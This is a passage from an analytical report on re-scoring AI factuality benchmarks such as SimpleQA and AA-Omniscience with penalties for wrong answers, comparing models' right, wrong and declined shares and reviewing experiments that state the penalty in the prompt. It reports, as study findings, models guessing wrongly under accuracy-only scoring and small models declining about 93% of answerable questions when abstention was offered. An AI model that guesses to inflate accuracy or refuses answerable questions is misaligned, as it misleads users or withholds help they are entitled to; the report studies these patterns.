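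| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4 (5) | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 9.2 (6) | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 (7) | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 (8) | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| Always-abstain policy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, GPT-4o drops from second place to sixth, and Claude 3 Haiku rises from last to fifth. At λ = 2, the two models that declined three quarters of the questions take the first two places. Some of the gaps are too small to rank the models reliably. At λ = 1, Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku score within about a point of each other, with 95% margins of error of about 1.4 to 2.3 points.

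Two models A and B tie when c_A − λw_A = c_B − λw_B. If A has both more right and more wrong answers, the crossing penalty is

λ* = (c_A − c_B) / (w_A − w_B).

Model A scores higher when the penalty is below λ*, and model B scores higher when it is above. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, λ* = 33.1 / 41.2, or about 0.8. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 74 more answers than Haiku, with 33 more right and 41 more wrong. Those extra answers are worth having only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If one model has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, there is no crossing and it leads at every penalty, as o1-preview does against GPT-4o.

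The always-abstain policy beats all eight models at λ = 1 and at λ = 2. A model beats it only while λ is below c/w, which is 0.89 for o1-preview and 0.63 for GPT-4o. As λ rises, GPT-4o therefore falls behind the always-abstain policy before it falls behind Haiku. At λ = 0.8, Haiku scores higher than GPT-4o, but both scores are negative, so a user with that penalty would do best to ask neither model. The crossing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at λ = 0.38 matters more in practice, because both models still score about 15 points there.

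Those negative scores depend on the filter. If 6% of the test had been questions that o1-preview was sure to get right, its score at λ = 1 would have been positive. The penalties at which its score equals another model's would have stayed the same, provided the other models also got the added questions right.

### SimpleQA Verified

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a version of SimpleQA cut down to 1,000 questions. The original set included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model could lose credit repeatedly for one gap in its knowledge. The Google team removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and answer types, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed.

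Correcting the labels and accepting near-misses on numbers made the test easier, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%. To restore the difficulty, the team then dropped 73 questions that leading models all got right, which lowered the score to 55.6%. At several earlier stages, they had also preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This probably favored questions on which GPT-4o and the Claude family are especially weak. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher.

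The team also changed how the grader treats hedged replies. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as incorrect under OpenAI's instructions but as not attempted under the revised ones. When incorrect answers are penalized, such a reply therefore no longer loses λ points.

Haas and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives re-scored results for eight of them, with ranks among all 13. The share of questions answered wrongly is the share attempted minus the share answered correctly.

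| | Right | Wrong | F-score | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.6 (1) | 11.7 (1) | −31.9 (4) |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 52.3 (2) | 7.2 (2) | −36.5 (5) |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 51.9 (3) | 3.9 (3) | −43.8 (6) |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 39.9 (4) | −19.7 (7) | −79.2 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 28.3 (7) | 2.9 (4) | −13.4 (1) |
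| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 24.6 (9) | −5.8 (5) | −28.9 (2) |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 23.4 (10) | −50.5 (12) | −124.0 (12) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 18.7 (11) | −8.9 (6) | −30.3 (3) |

Claude Opus 4 ranks seventh by F-score, fourth at λ = 1 and first at λ = 2. It overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro at λ = 1.32, but both scores are negative by then. Opus's score falls to zero at λ = 1.18 and Gemini's at 1.27. Always abstaining scores zero, so Gemini is the best choice up to λ = 1.27 and abstaining on every question is best above that. Opus was clearly more careful than Gemini, but it answered too few questions correctly to be the best choice at any penalty.

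### o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini

The crossing penalty is much lower in a comparison that Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's SimpleQA results. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but the crossing penalty is only 2 / 49, or about 0.04. The newer model therefore ranks higher if a wrong answer loses even a twentieth of the points that a right answer earns.

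OpenAI rounded the percentages, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, but the conclusion is the same across that range. For each extra right answer, o4-mini gave about 25 extra wrong ones. Few users would accept that exchange, yet it counts as an improvement in an accuracy table. The newer model does have the higher F-score, however, at 29.7% to 24.1%.

GPT-5 Mini on SimpleQA Verified is probably the same newer model, and the crossing penalty there is 5.7 / 50.4, or 0.11. That is more than twice as high but still far below any penalty a cautious user would choose.

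### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's headline score includes a penalty. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tried them on models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

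The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. It doesn't specify how much better, so the advice would hold at any penalty for wrong answers above zero. The headline figure is the net score (λ = 1) multiplied by 100. A fourth grade, partly correct, is for answers that are accurate but not precise enough ("25" when the reference is 24.8), and scores zero.

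Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above 0, so a policy of always abstaining would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points, answering 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered slightly more correctly (39%) but about 49% incorrectly, for a net score of about −10. The crossing penalty, at which the two models would tie, is only about 0.17 points per wrong answer. Artificial Analysis wrote in its announcement of the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. That is true of these questions, but the test's makers selected them for difficulty.

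### What the hallucination rate divides by

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. With c and w as before, it equals w / (1 − c). If a model gets more questions right but just as many wrong, the denominator shrinks and the rate rises. Here are two invented models that each get 37% of the questions wrong.

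| | Knows more | Knows less |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 20% |
| Wrong | 37% | 37% |
| Declined | 6% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 46% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 39% | 65% |
| Net score | 20 | −17 |

A reader who saw only the hallucination rates would probably pick the second model, even though nearly two thirds of its answers are wrong, compared with 39% of the first model's.

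The hallucination rate can still be useful because it estimates how often a model gives an answer when it lacks the correct one. The first model does this more often, in 37 of 43 such cases. Removing easy questions also leaves the rate unchanged. If the benchmark's makers dropped 30 of every 100 questions, all of which the first model answers correctly, the model's accuracy would fall from 57% to 39% and its net score from 20 to −14, but its hallucination rate would still be 86%. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer, however, needs the share of answers that are wrong.

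Published hallucination rates can exaggerate the difference between two products. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 88%, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly, with a rate of 58%. The rates differ by 30 points, but each is a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were about 40% for Gemini and 33% for Claude, a gap of 7 points. If a right answer earns one point, Gemini scores higher than Claude until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.5 points.

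### Current models

Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The shares of right and wrong answers follow from any two of the published figures. For Fable 5.1, 68 − 46 leaves 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the company's summary gives the net score (N = 0.54) and the hallucination rate (h = 0.11). Since N = c − h(1 − c), the share right is

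c = (N + h) / (1 + h) = 0.65 / 1.11,

or about 58.6%, which leaves about 4.6% wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.9% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

The two models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9.4 / 17.4, or about 0.54 points, though rounding in the published figures means it could be from about 0.5 to 0.6. Fable 5.1 is better for someone who loses less than half a point by a wrong answer, perhaps because they check every answer anyway. Gemini 4 Carbon is better for anyone who loses more than that, and its lead grows quickly as the penalty rises.

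Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to rank because its highest published accuracy, 66%, was measured at a slightly lower effort setting than its net score. If 66% also holds at the highest setting, 18% of its answers are wrong, and it ties with Fable 5.1 at λ = 0.5 and with Gemini 4 Carbon at about 0.55. It would then lead both models only between those two penalties, a range narrower than the rounding error.

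Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three by net score. Its net score is therefore at most about 46, and by the formula, it answers at most about 48% of questions correctly. Argon would overtake Carbon only at a penalty somewhere above 3. The model that leads at λ = 1 has neither the lowest hallucination rate nor the highest accuracy.

Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at the 2025 launch, beat the always-abstain policy only up to λ = 1.15. On a version of the test without the easiest questions, Fable 5.1 beats that policy up to a λ of about 3, and Gemini 4 Carbon up to about 13.

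These calculations would be unnecessary if every leaderboard published the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes scoring these three outcomes separately and publishing the abstention rate next to accuracy. From the three shares, a reader can compute the F-score, the hallucination rate and the score at any penalty, apart from small differences in how tests treat partly correct answers.

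### Accuracy and hallucination as parts of a larger index

Artificial Analysis also combines AA-Omniscience with other tests in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, but it doesn't use the net score there. According to VentureBeat, version 4 of the index gave accuracy and the hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights in version 5.0.1 as 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate.

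The always-abstain policy earns full credit for restraint. If version 4 used 1 minus the rate in the same way, the policy would have scored 6.25 index points on this test, compared with 5.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although both models had positive net scores. Claude would also have moved ahead of Gemini, which led by net score, 13 to 10. With the version 5 weights, the policy gets 5 points, Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, which is more sensible because the policy scores below both models.

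A model's index score can still fall when it learns more answers and makes no additional mistakes. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the 10% of questions it now declines or answers only in part, and changed nothing else, it would have 78% right and 22% wrong. The higher accuracy would add 1 point to the index. But the hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because every reply that wasn't right would now be wrong, and this would subtract about 1.6 points. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56. The problem affects only questions that a model previously declined or partly answered, because turning wrong answers into right ones improves both parts of the index.

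### Replies from models that never saw the penalty

Re-scoring grades old replies by a rule that the models weren't given. GPT-4o might have declined far more SimpleQA questions if the prompt had mentioned a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer. If so, its score of −83.4 misrepresents what it can do.

There is good evidence that abstention changes with the instructions. In its own run of *SimpleQA Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI originally gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch added a short instruction telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it reran, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A re-scored result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt,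 and the 2024 crossings might have occurred at quite different penalties under other wording.

Epoch AI reports plain accuracy. With that instruction, accuracy is a fairer measure of knowledge, because a reluctant model no longer loses credit for facts it knows, but the test no longer measures caution. When no model declines, w is 1 − c for every model, so the models rank in the same order at every penalty.

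Re-scoring does measure the results of a model's default behavior. If a user types only a question, and a wrong answer harms them twice as much as a right one helps, the λ = 2 column shows their outcome whether or not the model could have behaved differently. The objection therefore has little force for that user, but it matters more to a developer who can put the penalty in the prompt.

The re-scored figure is a lower bound for a model that can apply a stated rule well. Such a model could score 0 by declining every question, and it could do better if it had some idea of which answers were reliable. Wei and colleagues found signs in 2024 that models have some idea of this. They asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most frequent answer with how often that answer was right. For o1-preview, the two figures were roughly equal. If it had answered only when one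 reply came up in more than half of the attempts, its score at λ = 1 should have been above zero instead of −5.4, though this would have required 100 attempts per question. The models' stated confidence was less useful because, although it rose with accuracy, it was consistently too high. A model that compared it with the answering threshold would still have answered too often.

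## Experiments that tell models the penalty for a wrong answer

Re-scoring applies a penalty that was not in the prompt. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 stated the penalty in the prompt to test whether models would then decline more questions. Kalai and colleagues call a question with its scoring rule attached "open rubric" and one without it "closed rubric". They want existing benchmarks to adopt stated rules because the current ones rarely reward abstaining. Of ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and the credit was minimal.

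A model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises. If it declines a question at one penalty, it should also decline it at any higher penalty, unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the silent condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the stated condition, it also specified a credit of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. For a penalty of 0, the prompt instructed the model never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

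The researchers also tested each model with a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first; otherwise it abstains. The table gives the average score per question, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer.

| | Silent, λ = 0 | Silent, λ = 1 | Stated, λ = 0 | Stated, λ = 1 |
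|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4, with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

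Without the check, Opus has the lowest plain accuracy of the four models. When the evaluator subtracts a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer without telling the models, Opus moves up to second, scoring 0.07 against 0.05 for GPT-5 and 0.02 for Grok. When the models are told about the same penalty, Opus is last again, scoring 0.14 against 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.22 for Grok.

The silent replies account for most of this. A guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, says that the researchers collected these replies once and re-scored them at each penalty. The share of wrong answers is therefore the difference between the first two columns. The guide lists GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5, so the model version is uncertain.

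| Silent condition, no check | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Opus declined a third of the questions without being asked to, while GPT-5 and Grok answered nearly all of them. When the prompt mentioned the penalty, GPT-5 gained 13 points and Grok 20, because they had many more bad answers to withhold. Opus gained only 7 points, so it fell in the ranking even though its score doubled.

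Opus's second place was also narrow. Its 2-point lead over GPT-5 could be chance, because with 4,326 questions the 95% margin on each of these scores is between 2 and 3 points. With the consistency check and a silent penalty of 1, Opus scores 0.14, behind Grok at 0.21 and GPT-5 at 0.28. Opus ranked second only when the other models had neither an instruction nor a mechanism for declining.

The instruction to guess had the opposite effect, raising Opus's accuracy from 37% to 46%, but it changed the other three models' accuracy by no more than a percentage point. Opus had previously declined 33 of every 100 questions. If it answered the rest as before, it guessed about 9 of those 33 correctly and 24 incorrectly. Those guesses would have lowered its score at any penalty above 9/24 of a point, or about 0.38, per wrong answer. Declining those questions was therefore sensible for most purposes,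 even though it made the model look less knowledgeable.

In a separate run, telling models never to abstain reversed the accuracy ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. When the prompt contained only the question, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. With the instruction added, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so the original accuracy gap came from GPT-5-mini abstaining on questions it would usually have gotten wrong.

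### What the consistency check adds

In the silent condition, the check lowered every model's accuracy, by 13 points in Grok's case. Kalai and colleagues argue that a developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out. They argue that stating the rules removes this reason, because the check then improves the score at every penalty.

That is true of their results, but much of the gain comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it in the prompt. At λ = 1 the check also raised every model's score when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, and GPT-5's score rose more in that condition (23 points) than when the prompt stated the penalty (12 points). A developer judged on a penalised score would therefore adopt the check in either case. At λ = 0 the rule forbids abstaining, so the second step instead picks the better of the two answers, which adds 1 or 2 points.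 Stating the rule is still useful because it lets the same model guess on one test and abstain on another.

At λ = 1 the check was at least about as effective as telling the model the rule. Gemini scored 0.52 and GPT-5 0.28 with the check and no stated rule, compared with 0.46 and 0.18 with the stated rule and no check. For Grok and Opus the two methods were within a point of each other. The check takes more computation because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

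When told the rule but not given the check, all four models scored below the always-abstain policy at penalties of 3 and 9. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right at λ = 3, and fewer than 90% at λ = 9. The models still answered too often, although Kalai and colleagues found that a higher threshold led to more abstentions in all cases but one.

Replies to prompts that didn't state the penalty, re-scored at λ = 3, score about −0.13 for Gemini, −0.53 for Opus, −0.83 for GPT-5 and −0.92 for Grok. With the check for agreement between two answers, the scores are 0.34 for Gemini, −0.26 for Opus, roughly 0 for GPT-5 and −0.09 for Grok. Two answers that agree can both be wrong, and at this penalty each such case cancels three right answers.

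Kalai and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment as a controlled comparison of models. They used default settings, did no tuning and did not equalise costs. According to the guide to the code, Opus's replies cost $154, compared with $690 for GPT-5, $826 for Gemini and $950 for Grok. Opus may have done much less reasoning by default, so its last place in the stated condition is weak evidence that it handles penalties badly. Comparing each model with itself under different prompts is safer.

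They also concede that tests that don't state the penalty are closer to real use in one respect, since users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model that is cautious only when the prompt states the penalty will not be cautious with most users.

### More abstention without attention to the threshold

A model may abstain more under a stated rule because it compared its confidence with the threshold, or because the prompt presented declining as an option. To separate these explanations, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the threshold and the way the prompt offers abstention independently.

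The main experiment covers 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three successive training stages in four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. It uses 1,000 short factual questions from two older sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. Moon used the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain below a given probability and states the credit for abstaining. For 500 of the questions, half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

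The next table shows the percentage of those 500 questions that the models declined. The last two columns show larger models that Moon tested for comparison.

| Prompt | Mean of 12 checkpoints | OLMo 3, final | Tulu 3, final | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| t = 0.5 | 24 | 80 | 8 | 19 | 17 |
| t = 0.75 | 20 | 70 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| t = 0.9 | 19 | 68 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
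| No rule, with line | 54 | 58 | 23 | 42 | 18 |
| t = 0.5, with line | 93 | 97 | 82 | 63 | 38 |
| t = 0.75, with line | 91 | 97 | 76 | 66 | 40 |
| t = 0.9, with line | 92 | 98 | 78 | 66 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which is the same as raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher penalty should raise it.

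A model that declines 93% of questions at the lowest threshold has little room to decline more. Moon's results for four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, partly address this limitation. Those models declined between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line in place, which left plenty of room, but their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes to the wording had bigger effects than changing the threshold. The following prompts all used a threshold of 0.75 except the last, which had none.

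| Prompt | Declined |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| The same, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| A paraphrase that mentions no scores | 10% |
| The rule as points gained and lost | 24% |
| A paraphrase that names "I don't know" and gives all three scores | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

The line with "I abstain" both names a way to decline and limits the reply to a few words, and the experiment can't fully separate those effects. But asking only for brevity lowered abstention, while naming a reply without limiting its length raised it, so the naming is the more likely cause of the increase.

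### Why a high abstention rate is not evidence of following the rule

The always-abstain policy declines every question at every threshold, however likely it is to be right. An evaluator who tested it only at t = 0.9 might mistake it for an extremely careful model. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to change the threshold and see whether the model's decisions change.

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions on the same question were consistent across thresholds. If a model's estimated chance of being right is 60%, it should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and decline at 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. If it declines at 0.75 but answers at 0.9, no fixed estimate can justify both decisions. In the prompts without the extra line, checkpoints made inconsistent decisions of this kind on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%.

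Not all of these reversals are necessarily failures, because the number in the prompt could affect how confident the model is, and some reversals could be noise from small changes in wording. With the line in place, decisions were much more consistent, with reversals on only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. However, a model that declines nearly everything can easily be consistent. The final OLMo 3 model would have been following the rule if its actual confidence in 483 of its 500 answers had been below 50%.

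The model had enough information to do better. Moon took the answers each checkpoint gave when told never to abstain, asked the checkpoint in a new conversation whether each answer was correct, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". He adjusted these probabilities to match how often the answers were right, then applied the threshold to them outside the model. The table compares this external threshold with the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line. Scores are points per 100 questions, calculated from the averages for the 12 checkpoints.

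| Threshold (penalty) | Declined, with line | Declined, external threshold | Score, with line | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (λ = 1) | 93% | 54% | 5 | 18 |
| 0.75 (λ = 3) | 91% | 83% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 (λ = 9) | 92% | 96% | −5 | 1 |

The two policies decline similar shares of the questions at t = 0.75. But as the penalty rises, the share declined under the external threshold goes from 54% to 96%, while the share the prompted models decline stays the same. A policy with perfect knowledge of which answers were right would score about 47 at every penalty, so neither policy is close to the ideal.

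The external threshold is clearly better at λ = 1, where it answers more than six times as many questions as the prompted models. At λ = 3 the difference is within the margin of error. Moon also found no clear difference in quality when both policies answered the same number of questions, so the gain at λ = 1 probably comes from answering more of them. The prompted models were over-cautious at λ = 1, but anyone who assumed that more abstention is better would have read their 93% abstention rate as a good result.

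The line would also raise scores on some tests. Suppose the average checkpoint declined unanswerable questions exactly as often as these answerable ones, 20% of the time without the line and 91% with it. It gets at most about 47% of the answerable questions right without the line and about 8% with it. If each correct abstention earns one point, the crossing formula gives the prompt with the line a higher score once about 36% of the questions are unanswerable, or possibly at a lower share. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, the line would count as a large improvement, even though the model in this example cannot tell the two kinds of question apart.

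The 20% figure depends on how a grader recognises an abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted any reply that gave no answer as an abstention, even if the reply never said so. Without the extra line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence, and the grader inferred one in another 7.7%. Nearly all the abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were inferred, so a simpler grader that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" would have found almost none from these models.

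### When the model is told its chance of being right

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate well how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed the checkpoint its own answer to each of 50 questions, along with a stated probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for instance, the model should submit at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

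He measured how much the chance of submitting fell between those two thresholds for probabilities from 60% to 85%, where the rule calls for different actions at the two thresholds. He then subtracted the fall at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the rule calls for the same action at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

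Some models may have discounted the probability stated in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave it about as much weight as their own assessment of the answer. OLMo 3 mostly used the stated probability, but its choices still barely changed with the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.182, so part of the difficulty seems to be applying the rule when a concrete answer is present.

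Larger models did better on the arithmetic exercise, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31 on 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. An evaluator who tested only the arithmetic would have overestimated how well these models follow the rule.

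Moon trained the final OLMo 3 model to answer or decline according to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, with limited success. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an untrained threshold where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when asked for a reply of a few words, both versions answered about 93% of the questions at 0.75. The OLMo 3 results cover one training method on one small model, so they don't settle what training can do. The two-threshold method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which beat the always-abstain policy at the untrained threshold of 0.75.

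The external threshold can also fail when it is set on one collection of questions and used on another, even if every question in both has an answer. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the adjustment to PopQA, the policy answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. With the datasets swapped, the policy was too cautious but still beat the prompted models at t = 0.5.

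### Other tests of stated penalties

Moon reviews earlier work that found models react weakly to stated penalties. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu, Tam and colleagues attached rewards and penalties to multiple-choice questions. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their choices still differed from those that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the researchers gave them the decision by itself or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This fits Moon's finding that the abstract version of his exercise was easier.

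*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduced a test called RiskEval and reported a more negative result: models abstained at almost the same rate whatever the stated penalty. Applying the threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores, so that confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong, Li and colleagues, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for an error. The models reacted far more strongly to the reward. For a model that maximises its expected score, the two are interchangeable. If an abstention earns b points, answering pays when

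p − λ(1 − p) > b, that is, when p > (b + λ) / (1 + λ).

With b = 0 and λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An evaluator can raise it to 0.75 by setting either λ to 3 or b to 0.5, and a model that follows the rule should behave the same either way. A model that reacts to only one of these changes is responding to how the rule is described rather than to the threshold.

This seems to conflict with Moon's experiment, in which the prompt gave a numerical reward for abstaining and raising it had no effect. Moon suggests that having a reward matters more than its size. His own data show a similar pattern. With the "I abstain" line in place, adding a rule with a threshold of 0.5 raised average abstention from 54% to 93%, but raising the threshold further had no effect.

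Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-framed no-valid-option MCQA*, used multiple-choice questions in which no option is right. Suppose a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2. Divided by 4, those penalties are λ = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds about 11%, 20% and 33%, respectively. A model that recognises that every option is wrong should abstain at all three penalties. A model that wrongly assumes one of four options is right, but cannot tell which, would estimate a 25% chance of being correct, so it should guess at the first two penalties and abstain at the third. The size of the penalty therefore changes the best choice only for a model that has failed to recognise that no option is right. Kim and Jung found that an explicit instruction to abstain changed behavior more than the penalty did.

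Across these studies, models adjust too little when the penalty changes, and the way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the size of the penalty. Applying a threshold outside the model usually helped, provided that researchers had suitable data for setting it.

Results differ on whether models react to the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that leading models decline more questions as the stakes rise. So did Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*, although GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even when told to answer above a confidence of only 10%. RiskEval and Moon's experiment showed almost no reaction. Model size may partly explain why Moon's results differ, since his 12 main checkpoints are small and in three families the larger model reacted more in his exercise with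 supplied probabilities. He also tested his four final checkpoints on questions from SimpleQA Verified, using the same rule as Kalai and colleagues. Like the frontier models, they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, but none declined detectably more questions at 9. No study has yet varied model size, wording and question type together, so the cause of the differing results remains unknown.

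*Honesty over accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded weakly to it, but that separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. An organisation that knows how serious its mistakes are may therefore do better to train a model for that penalty than to state it in a prompt. A benchmark that states several penalties would not reveal this advantage, because each model is trained for only one.

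### Why exam-style negative marking can leave a ranking almost unchanged

Penalties do not always reorder models. In a comparison of 31 models under six exam-style scoring schemes, the ranking with negative marking had a high rank correlation with the ranking by plain accuracy. That looks hard to reconcile with the reversals on SimpleQA, but both follow from the same formula. If a model answers a share s of the questions and gets a share c right, its score is

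c − λ(s − c) = (1 + λ)c − λs.

When all models answer the same share of questions, the second term is the same for each, so their ranking is the same as their ranking by accuracy. The 31 models answered most of the easier questions, so their shares could not differ much there, and the penalty could do little to change the ranking.

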